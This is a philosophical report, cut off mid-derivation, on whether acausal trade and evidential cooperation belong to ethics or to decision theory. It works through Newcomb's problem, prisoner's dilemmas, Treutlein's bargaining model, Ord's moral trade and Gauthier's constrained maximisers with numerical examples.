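# Acausal Trade: Ethics, Decision Theory or a Category of Its Own?

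## What acausal trade is, and what it would mean for it to be ethics

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. Suppose two people live so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Each does something the other would want done, though she can never find out whether the other has done the same. She does it either because her own choice is evidence of what the other chooses or because she expects the other to have predicted her choice. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her values and beliefs.

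Such a trade needs partners who care about more than their own surroundings. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that if we take the values of similar agents in distant parts of a very large universe into account, they become more likely to do the same for us. In one example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with very little suffering left, while an agent who cares mostly about art lives in a world full of both art and suffering. Each could do far more at home for the other's cause than for her own, and if they reason alike, each has a reason to do so.

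An onlooker would take either agent for an altruist, though it is disputed whether the onlooker would be right. The reasons for such cooperation might be ordinary moral reasons, they might follow from a theory of rational choice applied to whatever the agent wants, or they might belong to a category of their own.

The term "acausal trade" has a narrow and a broad use. In the narrow use, each party conditions her act on a prediction of the other's. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, describe it as "I do this thing for you if you do this other thing for me", and add that the agents in such stories often try to simulate each other. This can lead to an infinite regress. Suppose Ann and Ben each cooperate only if the other does. Ann must work out what Ben will do, which depends on what Ben expects of Ann, which depends on what Ann expects of Ben, and so on.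 The regress doesn't always prevent cooperation. Oesterheld points to a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues in which programs with access to each other's source code cooperate.

In the broad sense of the term, acausal trade requires only that agents' choices be correlated, and the agents don't have to model each other in detail. Two agents who reason alike will tend to choose alike, so each can treat her own choice as evidence of the other's. Oesterheld suggests seeing this as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' knowledge already implies the correlation, and Armstrong, in *"Fully" acausal trade*, illustrates the term with a game against a copy of oneself in the next room or the next universe. Others use the term more narrowly. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reserves it for agents who reach an agreement through mutual simulation, and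 distinguishes it from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal to serve the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents serve one's own. The rest of this report uses the broad sense, which includes ECL, because a reason to help a stranger who will never know about it raises the same question about ethics whether it rests on prediction or on resemblance.

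### Newcomb's problem and four theories of choice

Whether anyone should trade this way depends on how a rational agent treats facts that her choice reveals but does not cause. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, raises this question. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and leaving it empty otherwise. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a record of 99% correct predictions.

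Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. The opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing she does can change that, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than she would have by taking only the opaque one. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she usually gets $1,000 in total.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world if she learned she had done it. With a 99% accurate predictor, if she learned that she had taken only the opaque box, she would expect $990,000 on average. If she learned that she had taken both, she would expect $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box. With these prizes, and equal accuracy for both kinds of chooser, she would make the same choice at any accuracy above 50.05%.

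Yudkowsky and Soares offer functional decision theory as a replacement for both causal and evidential decision theory. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and chooses the output that would have the best results given that other things in the world may compute or model the same function. She and a good predictor are like two calculators that show the same answer to the same sum if both work properly, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She differs from an evidential reasoner when a correlation has some other source. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the usual account, an evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while a functional reasoner smokes because the lesion does not model her reasoning. Defenders of evidential decision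 theory reply that the evidential reasoner already feels the urge to smoke before she decides, so smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion.

That dispute matters for trade with strangers because functional reasoning is clearest with exact copies, and distant partners will be rough copies at best. Nguyen and Aldred note that the theory has no clear formalization, which leaves open how it extends to agents who are merely similar.

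Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she learned her own situation. A variant of Newcomb's problem in Drescher's 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, shows how this differs from evidential reasoning that updates on what the agent sees. Both boxes are transparent, and the small one holds a thousand dollars. The predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars in the large box, and fills it only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. When an evidential reasoner who updates sees the million, she takes both boxes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about what the large box contains. An updateless reasoner leaves the thousand, because people with a policy of taking both do not find the million there in the first place. Drescher also favours leaving it, and admits that the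 advice is shockingly counterintuitive.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking two boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a rational person would take both boxes when facing the kind of predictor that could exist today, which works from statistical patterns in people. He makes an exception for a predictor so accurate that its predictions require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice affects what goes into the box. In that case, even a causal reasoner takes one box. This exception could give a causal decision theorist a reason to make some trades of the narrow kind, in which the parties simulate each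 other, but not trades in which two agents merely think alike.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Only one party in Newcomb's problem wants anything, while the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has two who do. Each player writes down "cooperate" or "defect" without communicating with the other, and each cares only about her own expected winnings. There are no later rounds, and no reputation is at stake. In Drescher's version, the payoffs to one player are as follows.

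| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She cooperates** | $99 | $0 |
| **She defects** | $100 | $1 |

A causal reasoner treats the probability r that the other player cooperates as independent of her own act. Cooperating is then worth 99r dollars to her, and defecting is worth 100r + (1 − r), or 99r + 1. Defecting is worth one dollar more for every value of r, so she always defects. If the other player reasons the same way, each leaves with $1 when each could have had $99.

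An evidential reasoner needs two probabilities in place of r. Let p be the probability that the other cooperates given that she does, and q the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating is worth 99p and defecting 99q + 1. She therefore cooperates when

99p > 99q + 1, that is, when p − q > 1/99.

The gap p − q is the decision correlation, or how much higher the probability that the other cooperates is if she cooperates than if she defects. For cooperating to be worth more, the gap has to be at least a little over one percentage point. Suppose she thinks the other is 52% likely to cooperate if she cooperates and 50% likely if she defects. Cooperating is then worth $51.48 and defecting $50.50. If the 52% were 50.5% instead, defecting would be worth about fifty cents more than cooperating.

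Drescher's numbers make cooperation easy to justify. In games of this type, where defecting gains the same amount whatever the others do, the threshold correlation for cooperating is that gain divided by the value of the others' cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares set an agent against her psychological twin, with a thousand dollars to gain by defecting and a million depending on the twin's choice, so the threshold is one in a thousand. The stakes match those of Newcomb's problem because the two problems share a structure, as David Lewis showed in 1979. Cooperation is harder to justify in Oesterheld's twenty-player game, where cooperating gives each of the other nineteen $2 and defecting gives oneself $5. The average correlation with the others must then exceed 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, which is a lot to expect between two human strangers.

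The correlation also depends on what the player knows. In another of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a postal worker who has almost always predicted replies correctly tells a player in the twenty-person game that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player can now infer almost nothing about the others' choices from her own, so p and q are nearly equal and she defects. The postal worker has told everyone something similar, so nearly everyone defects. An updateless player can still follow a policy of cooperating, because she judges the policy by what she knew before she heard the prediction.

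Douglas Hofstadter named cooperation on such grounds "superrationality" in 1983. He argued that equally rational players will reach the same answer, so each should give the answer that is best if all of them give it. In a passage that Oesterheld quotes, Hofstadter compares the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. The comparison assumes that the dilemma has one correct answer, which competent people will find. When Hofstadter put a game of this kind to twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. This evidence is anecdotal, but it counts against assuming that clever people will converge on cooperation by themselves.

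Not everyone accepts that the correlation is a reason to cooperate. Neal holds that, on the usual assumptions about what the players want, defecting is the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* raises a problem for those who do accept it, by challenging the common belief that agents who follow functional decision theory can count on cooperating with their twins.

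### What a theory of choice leaves open

First-order ethics is about which acts are right and whose interests count. It includes questions such as whether a lie can be justified and whether animals' pain matters as much as ours, but not what morality is or whether there are moral facts. Normative decision theory is about which act an agent should choose given her values and beliefs, whatever those values are, so it does not establish whether suffering is bad.

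This is because such theories start from goals and don't produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as a set of rules for using beliefs and goals to select an action. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the goals came from Drescher's stipulation that each player wants only her own money.

Relaxing the stipulation can change the verdict without changing the decision theory. Suppose a causal reasoner values the other player's dollar as much as her own. Mutual cooperation is now worth 198 to her, mutual defection 2, and a split result 100 whichever of them gets the money, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. In fact, she will cooperate as long as she values the other's dollar at more than 1/99 of her own, the same threshold that the evidential reasoner needed for her correlation. An observer who saw only that a player cooperated could not tell whether the reason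 was a slight concern for the other player or a slight resemblance to her, though ordinary speech would call only the concern moral.

### Three things a reduction could mean

People who say that acausal trade is really ethics, or that ethics is really acausal trade, are claiming a reduction, in which one kind of reason is nothing more than the other. They may mean that the two lead to the same verdicts, that one explains the other, or that one gets its authority from the other.

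A reduction of verdicts holds if moral reasoning and trading reasoning lead to the same acts in every case. Agreement in one game is weak evidence for this, because the two can agree by coincidence, as they do at 1/99. A single clear disagreement would refute the reduction, so this is the version that examples can test.

A reduction of explanations also requires that the same consideration make the act right. Hofstadter's players show that people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would feel better about a small sum earned by cooperating than a larger one earned by defecting. Charles Brenner cooperated because he did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter had hoped they would cooperate, but complained that they had done so for the wrong reasons. Martin Gardner saw reason to defect for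 the money and to cooperate for his own satisfaction and "by the Kantian imperative", and with a sigh he defected.

An explanatory reduction of ethics to acausal trade implies that cheating a stranger is wrong because it is evidence that people who think like the cheater are causing losses elsewhere, as judged by the cheater's own values. Most of us would say it is wrong because of what it does to the stranger. This does not disprove the reduction, since people can be mistaken about why their own principles hold. But its proponents have to explain why the ordinary answer is mistaken, and showing that trade and ethics agree about which acts are wrong does not explain that.

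On a common view, morality has authority even over people who do not care about others, so a person has a duty not to torture whether or not she wants anything that the duty protects. Decision theory gives an agent reasons only through goals she already has. If nothing that happens in distant places matters to her, no distant partner has anything to offer. Reducing moral authority to the authority of trade would answer an egoist who asks why she should treat others well, but only if she accepts a non-causal theory of choice and wants something that others control. Morality would have no authority over an egoist who fails either condition.

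A consideration can also have authority over what we do without explaining why it is right or wrong. A vigilant police force gives a thief an excellent reason not to steal, but it isn't what makes stealing wrong. Acausal trade might likewise give agents an additional motive for decent conduct without explaining what makes it decent.

### Two directions

A reduction also has a direction. Morality might follow from trade, if one can start with agents who have any goals whatever, add a theory of choice, and derive rules for treating other people well. Drescher hopes for something like this, and remarks that the case for cooperation begins to sound like the Golden Rule or Kant's categorical imperative. He also concedes that his argument assumes perfectly rational players who know that the others are perfectly rational, and that he knows of no satisfactory treatment of imperfectly rational ones.

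Alternatively, acausal trade might be part of morality. Many people judge acts by universalization, asking what would happen if everyone in a similar position did the same. A person who does so will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without estimating how closely the other player's choice correlates with hers. Learning that the choices are correlated would give her a selfish reason to do what she had already decided to do on moral grounds.

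If morality comes from trade, we need to explain why it protects those who have nothing to trade. The opposite view, that trade is only morality under another name, has trouble with bargains that no moral view would have called for. Nguyen and Aldred imagine distant agents who want our part of the universe to contain lots of green triangles because they find that funny. Given the right correlations, we would have a reason to make green triangles, but Nguyen and Aldred think it a stretch to call that a moral trade.

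Formal models do not settle whether impartial morality derives from acausal trade. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) models agents in separate rooms who never meet, but who can each give up some of their own utility to raise that of others. He sets aside trade behind a veil of ignorance, John Rawls's device of choosing principles without knowing who one will turn out to be, and stipulates that an agent owes nothing to values she might have had but doesn't. Without that stipulation, he warns, acausal trade might reduce to everyone maximizing one universal utility function. An egoist who reached that point by bargaining could say that she had derived impartial morality from trade. A utilitarian maximizing the same function could answer that she had held this view from the start and that the bargaining was unnecessary.

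Five positions on these questions have defenders or obvious appeal, and most have already come up in some form. The new one is Critch's position in *acausal normalcy*, which focuses less on bargains between particular partners than on norms that a great many agents could share.

| Position | Source of the reason to cooperate | Reduction claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is rational choice applied to one's own values | The agent's existing goals, as in Oesterheld | None: ethics supplies goals, trade serves them |
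| Morality can be derived from it | Choice among agents who reason alike, as in Drescher | Morality to trade |
| Shared norms matter more than bargains | Norms that many distant agents could work out, as in Critch | Partial, by way of the norms |
| Ordinary moral reasoning already covers it | Moral principles such as universalization | Trade to morality |
| No trade takes place | None: correlation without causation is no reason, as for Neal | Nothing to reduce |

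## The view that it is rational choice applied to one's own values

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It has no sympathy and no sense of duty or fairness. If it would still accept an acausal trade, the reason to accept can't be that the trade is kind, dutiful or fair. Any agent that wanted something distant agents could supply would have the same reason to accept.

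The main attraction of leaving acausal trade to decision theory is that decision theory serves whatever goals an agent already has. Oesterheld imagines twenty pure sadists playing his donation game, where the prize is hours of torturing a slave instead of money. If the sadists' choices are correlated enough, each can expect more hours by cooperating. A decent onlooker would hope that they all defect, because there would be less torture. Cooperating would be rational for twenty kind people under the same theory, so the theory's advice can't be moral advice.

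### From a large universe to compromise values

Oesterheld's case for ECL begins with the size of the universe. We can observe only part of it, and he thinks the whole probably holds a vast number of agents who will never be in contact with us. Space may be infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model. Someone who gives a large universe only a 50% chance still has a reason to act as though she lives in one, because her choices would be correlated with those of many more agents if the universe were large. This doesn't hold for all values, since a person who cares about average welfare may have more influence in a small universe.

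Some of these agents must reason as we do but value different things, because there would be little to trade with agents who wanted exactly what we want. Oesterheld sees no reason why the way a person makes decisions should determine what they want. He points out that Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik both take non-causal considerations seriously but have very different values. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of one agent who can win apples and another who can win money. If they want their prizes equally, they face the same decision. This argument is convincing for a simple choice, such as whether to press a button, but less so for whole civilisations, whose values and habits of thought may have developed together. Some critics also doubt that the necessary correlations exist at all.

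The correlations needn't be strong if there are enough agents. Suppose that one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate. She can then expect ten million more cooperators. Oesterheld stresses that this isn't a bet on a tiny chance of a huge prize. If the others' choices are mostly independent of one another, she can be nearly certain of getting a large number of them.

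The agents also have to care about what happens far away, which excludes egoists and people whose ethics concerns only their own conduct. Oesterheld concedes that concern seems to fall with distance, since most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give little to charities abroad. Cooperators must also have some idea of what the others want. The CLR post suggests starting with the values we find on Earth, because our world probably resembles some of the others.

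Agents can gain from trade wherever they can serve each other's values more easily than their own. Suppose two agents can each take some benefit for themselves or give the other a slightly larger one. Both end up slightly better off if both give than if both take. An agent who favours her own values even a little will sometimes take when she should have given, and so will her counterpart. Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should pursue the same compromise values, an impartially weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. He admits that he has no general proof that a biased compromise always wastes some of the gains.

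A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi supports using a sum. If the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every party likes it at least as much, then the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and even allows an agent to give all the weight to herself. Oesterheld favors impartial weights on the grounds that they get an agent the most of what she wanted in the first place.

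### An exchange of 10 units for 30

Take two civilisations that will never be in contact. Each can use its resources to produce either 10 units of its own good or 30 units of the other's. The outcomes for each, in units of its own good, are as follows.

| | The other helps | The other doesn't help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It helps** | 30 | 0 |
| **It doesn't help** | 40 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. With p and q again standing for the probabilities that the other helps if this one does and if it doesn't, helping is worth 30p and not helping is worth 30q + 10. A civilisation that reasons evidentially therefore helps when

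30p > 30q + 10, that is, when p − q > 1/3.

Let p be the chance that the other agent helps if one helps it, and q the chance that it helps if one doesn't. With p at 80% and q at 20%, helping is worth 24 units and not helping is worth 16. With p at 60% and q at 40%, helping is worth 18 units and not helping is worth 22. If p and q are both 95%, helping doesn't make the other agent more likely to help, so it is worth 10 units less than not helping.

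Suppose the paperclip maximiser runs one civilisation, and people who want there to be more happy lives run the other. With p and q at 80% and 20%, the machine spends everything it has on happy lives, because it can then expect 24 units of paperclips instead of 16. It compares only quantities of paperclips, so it never has to decide how many paperclips a happy life is worth. If the gap between p and q fell to 0.3, it would go back to making paperclips, while someone who cared about the lives for their own sake might carry on. It would also go back if it learned beforehand what the other civilisation had done, unless it was updateless.

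One might object that a machine that has adopted compromise values no longer values only paperclips. Oesterheld answers a related claim with the example of an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves as though she had purely Catholic goals, because those around her punish anyone who isn't a good Catholic. Nobody would say that she had discovered a new morality, or that egoism had turned out to be Catholicism. This answer works as long as the machine still pursues the compromise for the sake of paperclips. If it rewrote itself to pursue the compromise as an end in itself, its successor really would have new values, even though the machine made the change to get more paperclips.

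### Help without direct reciprocity

In the example above, each civilisation helps the one that may help it, as people do when they exchange favours. ECL doesn't need the help to be mutual. Oesterheld describes a circle of six players who can each either take $2 or give $5 to the next player, so nobody can repay the person who helped her. If they played repeatedly, a player's gift might lead the others to give in turn until she received one herself, but one unreliable player would be enough to stop this. If the players' choices are correlated, they can have reason to give even in a single round. Each should give if her giving makes the player behind her at least 40 percentage points more likely to give, because a 40% chance of $5 is worth the $2 she gives up.

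Oesterheld then arranges the players in a long line instead of a circle. The first player has nobody behind her, and the last has nobody to help. If the players don't know their places, each probably has someone behind her who faces the same choice, so each still has a reason to give. If they do know their places, the first player has no reason to give. The second can work this out, so she keeps her money too, and so on along the line, though updateless players avoid this collapse.

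The same thing can happen among civilisations. Suppose Ada's civilisation can help Bo's with very few resources, and Bo's can't do anything for hers, but Cy's can. Ada's choice is correlated with Cy's, so helping Bo is evidence that Cy's civilisation will help hers. She helps for that reason, though it would look like charity to an onlooker who saw only her and Bo. According to the CLR post, one should help whichever values one can help most and expect whoever is best placed to help one's own values to do the same.

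Oesterheld thinks Ada can't save resources by helping only those who are able to help her. If she looks for rules that exclude others to her own advantage, that is evidence that agents like her are looking for rules that exclude her. The one exception he allows is that she can exclude agents who don't cooperate on these grounds at all, because all cooperators know that such a rule will never exclude them.

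Pretending to help would be equally pointless. In ordinary trade, people can gain by looking more generous than they are, but in acausal trade the other parties can't observe what one does. A half-hearted effort is only evidence that agents elsewhere are making half-hearted efforts too.

### When the parties are unequal

It is harder to say what counts as cooperating when the two sides face different numbers. Suppose Ada's civilisation can still produce 10 units of its own good or 30 of Bo's, while Bo's can produce 10 units of its own or 12 of Ada's. Let the decision correlation be 0.6. If each devotes everything to the other, Ada's civilisation gives up 10 units for an expected gain of 7.2, so she refuses. Bo's civilisation gives up 10 units for an expected gain of 18, so Bo would accept.

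They can still trade on other terms. If Ada devotes 65% of her resources to Bo's good and Bo devotes all of his to hers, she gives up 6.5 units for an expected 7.2, and he gives up 10 for an expected 11.7. Both come out ahead if she devotes between about 56% and 72%. But they can't discuss the share, so they have to arrive at the same terms independently, and their choices have to stay correlated even though their situations differ.

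Inequality can also appear after the terms are settled. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two people will each use a machine that makes cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla and the other has the opposite taste, but on the first day neither knows which flavour the machine makes. Each can send one portion to himself or a portion 20% larger to the other. The best plan on the first day is to send all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more. If the flavours are equally likely, this is worth 2.2 to each on average, counting a portion of the less-liked flavour as 1, compared with 1.5 if each keeps his own. On the second day they learn that the cake is vanilla. The strawberry lover now gets nothing from the plan, but if he is updateless he still sends his cake to the other person. He knowingly makes a sacrifice that benefits a stranger, though the stranger's good is not among his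 reasons.

Researchers have since studied unequal parties separately. CLR's *Overview* of work on ECL includes two pieces from 2023, *Asymmetric ECL* and *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence*, although the centre no longer treats ECL as a research priority. Treutlein's report, first written in 2018 and heavily revised in 2023, gives a fuller model of how such parties might agree on terms.

### Treutlein's model

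Treutlein models ECL as a bargain between players who know little about one another. Each player lives in a part of the universe that the others can't reach, and has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances. It knows its own type and has beliefs about how common the other types are. It then chooses an action, such as dividing its resources between its own values and other players'.

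He uses the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what everyone would get without a deal, and picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over that point. In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gains one unit of utility from each unit spent on her values. Bob's returns diminish separately in each place, so he gains more from the first units Alice spends on him where she is than from the last units he spends on himself where he is. Without a deal, Alice has a utility of 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under Nash's solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob, and Bob spends about 3.15 on Alice. Her utility rises to about 11.3 and his to about 3.85.

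If the same rule is applied to Ada's and Bo's expected gains, Ada devotes about 64% of her resources to Bo's good. Treutlein uses this rule, Nash's solution, because it follows from a few simple axioms and is already well known, so agents who think alike but can't talk to each other might converge on it.

Oesterheld considered adding up everyone's utilities after rescaling them to have the same variance. Treutlein agrees that everyone must maximise the same weighted sum to achieve all the possible gains from trade, but shows that these weights can leave a player worse off than having no deal. In a game where both players would get 0 without a deal, maximising the rescaled sum gives one player −1 and the other 3, so the first player would refuse. A utilitarian might well tell her to accept, since the total rises by 2 if the units are comparable. Treutlein's requirement that everyone gain is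 based on what a rational player would agree to, and it limits the sacrifices such a deal can involve.

Beliefs enter the model in two places. One is a player's estimate of who else is out there. If utilities simply add up across separate places, the expected utility of a player of type t is

what it produces for itself + (n − 1) × the sum, over all types t′, of p(t′ | t) × what a player of type t′ produces for it,

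where n is the number of players and p(t′ | t) is the probability it gives to any other player being of type t′. In a very large universe the first term hardly matters. What a player loses by compromising is mainly what others of its own type will no longer do for their shared values, because they compromise too. A compromise benefits a type if the expected help from other types outweighs this loss.

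This changes what follows from the 10-and-30 example. Suppose there are only two types and everyone follows the compromise. Each player of the other type adds 30 units to one's good, and each player of one's own type takes away 10. Cooperation is worthwhile if the other type makes up more than a quarter of the other players. If the two types are equally common but the correlations are imperfect, cooperation is worthwhile only if one's choice is more than a third as correlated with the other type's choices as with one's own type's. The correlations can all be tiny, as long as this ratio holds. A civilisation whose choices are ten times as strongly correlated with those of its own kind should make its own good.

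The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defines a dependency equilibrium as a set of beliefs about everyone's actions in which each action a player might take is the best one for that player, given what the action indicates about what the others will do. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player instead treats the others' choices as independent of its own, which here means serving only its own values. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and Nash's bargaining solution is also one if the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium.

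The theorem shows only that some consistent set of beliefs would support cooperation. It doesn't give anyone evidence for those beliefs, and Treutlein says that he leaves aside how one could tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other. He also doubts that an agent can first work out what her choices indicate and then choose, because the other agent is trying to work out the same thing about her, so each is already making decisions while forming beliefs. Max Daniel, who commented on an earlier draft, connected this difficulty with his own doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

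Even if the correlations hold, a player who is certain that everyone else is of its own type has nobody to trade with. Players who disagree about how common the types are will find fewer deals that look good to both. The gains can also shrink quickly as a player comes to think partners are rarer. In one of Treutlein's examples, they fall roughly with the square of the probability that another player is of the other type. For most of his results, Treutlein also assumes that each place contributes separately to a player's utility, which fits a utilitarian who wants the most total happiness but excludes one who wants the highest average.

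A group of players may do better by leaving the general compromise and making a smaller one. If the players left outside go back to serving themselves, there may be no compromise that every possible group has reason to stay in. This can happen because cooperation between two players can make a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### Moral trade between people who can talk

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) studies bargains over moral values in a more familiar setting. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Suppose Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of animals. Her friend Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each gets more of what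 they care about for a small personal sacrifice.

Even people with opposing moral views can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to one for gun control. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both support. Ord calls this a pure moral trade because both parties think the result is morally better. In a mixed moral trade, one party's only gain may be personal, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat.

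On Ord's definition, the parties to a moral trade must trade because their moral views differ, as well as both think the outcome morally better. Two charity directors who swap a car for a new website may both think the outcome morally better, but they trade because they need different things. An exchange between civilisations with different moral views can be a pure moral trade. An exchange with the paperclip maximiser is at most a mixed one, since no one considers more paperclips a moral improvement.

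Victoria and Paul can talk, which makes it easier to agree on terms, but they still have to trust each other. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat, and she can ask him or check from time to time. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Ord thinks this is much harder to establish, since even Paul may not know.

Distant civilisations can't check on each other, so for them both problems depend only on the correlation between their decisions. Let p be the probability that the other helps if one helps, and q the probability that the other helps if one doesn't. The difference, p − q, measures what one gains by helping. Moral traders on Earth also want to know this difference, but they can use promises and inspections, while the parties in ECL have only their resemblance to each other to go on.

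Ord observes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may be bad at keeping such deals. If nobody can enforce the agreement and breaking it won't harm Victoria's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that she should keep her money once Paul has done his part. An evidential reasoner might answer that breaking the deal is evidence that people like her are breaking theirs elsewhere. Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise doesn't need that argument. So one person can keep a deal because of a theory of choice, and another because of a moral rule.

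### Does a bargain over moral values stay outside ethics?

Ord points out that economists already count moral preferences as preferences. To an economist, Victoria's wish to spare animals is one more thing she wants, and moral trade is one more kind of trade. The decision-theoretic view treats a civilisation that wants to reduce suffering in the same way. It replaces the machine's goal of making paperclips with the civilisation's moral aims and keeps the rest of the argument the same.

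But a moral aim can restrict what its holder is willing to offer. Suppose Ada could relieve 10 units of suffering at home but instead makes art for someone far away, because her doing so is evidence that others will relieve 30 units elsewhere. A utilitarian would approve, because more suffering is relieved. But if Ada thinks she owes help to the people around her, relief on another planet doesn't fulfill that obligation. Ord accepts that many moral views forbid certain acts even when they would have good results, and that people who hold such views can't offer those acts in a trade.

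Oesterheld similarly concedes that his argument appeals to the consequentialist part of a person's values. In a survey he cites, 23.6% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, while 44.1% favoured an ethics of duty or virtue. He argues that people who refuse to kill usually also want there to be fewer murders, so they too have something to gain from distant cooperators. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish what they may give up in return. A defender of the view can add Ada's duty to her list of values and apply decision theory to the longer list. The calculation then gives the right answer, but it depends on a moral judgement that Ada had to make beforehand.

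The same division appears with motives. If Paul gives up meat only because of the deal, his act may have little moral worth, even though animals benefit. Ord mentions John Rawls's distinction between a modus vivendi, in which people with different views collaborate because it suits them, and an overlapping consensus, in which they do so "for the right reasons". On the decision-theoretic view, every acausal trade is a modus vivendi. That will always be true of the paperclip maximiser's trades, but people can change. Ord recalls Aristotle's claim that we become just by doing just acts, even if we begin for the wrong reasons. After some years without meat, Paul may start to care about animals, and he would then carry on even if Victoria stopped paying. The decision-theoretic view assumes that traders' values stay the same, so it fits the maximiser better than it fits Paul.

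The terms of a bargain are open to moral criticism too. In Oesterheld's example of a millionaire and a beggar, a compromise that gave their wishes equal weight would make the millionaire spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little back. He rejects this compromise because she would have no reason to join. He also suggests that each set of values should gain in proportion to the resources behind it, however likely those values are to be correct. Both points make sense if the aim is a deal that everyone will accept. But many people would say that the beggar's need gives him a stronger claim, and the millionaire's refusal would not show that they are wrong.

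People outside the bargain may have the strongest complaint. Ord warns that moral trade isn't guaranteed to make the world better, since it has to satisfy only the parties' own views. He thinks it unlikely to do much harm if people of all moral views take part. In Oesterheld's example of the sadists, the slaves who suffer are not players in the game. When all the sadists cooperate, each gets more of what he values, and the slaves are tortured for more hours.

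## The view that morality can be derived from acausal trade

On the decision-theoretic view, the sadists in Oesterheld's game reason correctly, and anyone who objects to their actions has to object on ethical grounds. Some philosophers, however, have hoped to derive morality from rational choice by showing that anyone who pursues her goals intelligently enough will treat other people decently, whatever her goals are. If the reason she does so is that her choices are correlated with other people's, then morality follows from acausal trade.

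The best-known modern attempt to derive morality from self-interest is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). It relies on people who can meet and assess one another, a requirement the acausal version drops. Gauthier defends the traditional idea that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists usually identify rationality with maximising one's own utility, which makes it hard to see how such a constraint could be rational. Gauthier's answer starts from the prisoner's dilemma, where players who each maximise their own utility end up with less than they could all have had. He assumes that the parties take no interest in one another's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that theorists of this kind avoid assuming any preference for moral behaviour, because they want to ground morality in self-interest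 alone.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act that is best for her at the time. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial plan when she expects the others to do theirs, even if she could gain by cheating. If she expects them to cheat, she does what is best for herself. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh divides the argument into two steps. The first is that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because constrained maximisers do better with one another. The second is that once someone has this disposition, it is rational to act on it.

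The first step depends on how well people can read each other. A constrained maximiser would gain nothing from her disposition if nobody could tell her from a cheat. Gauthier calls people "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell how they are disposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public.

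A small model shows how well people have to read each other. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let m be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser passes for one of them and exploits her. In all other meetings both players defect. On average the two kinds of player get

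constrained: 1 + rm − (1 − r)e

straightforward: 1 + 2re

so the constrained disposition pays when

m > (1 + 1/r)e.

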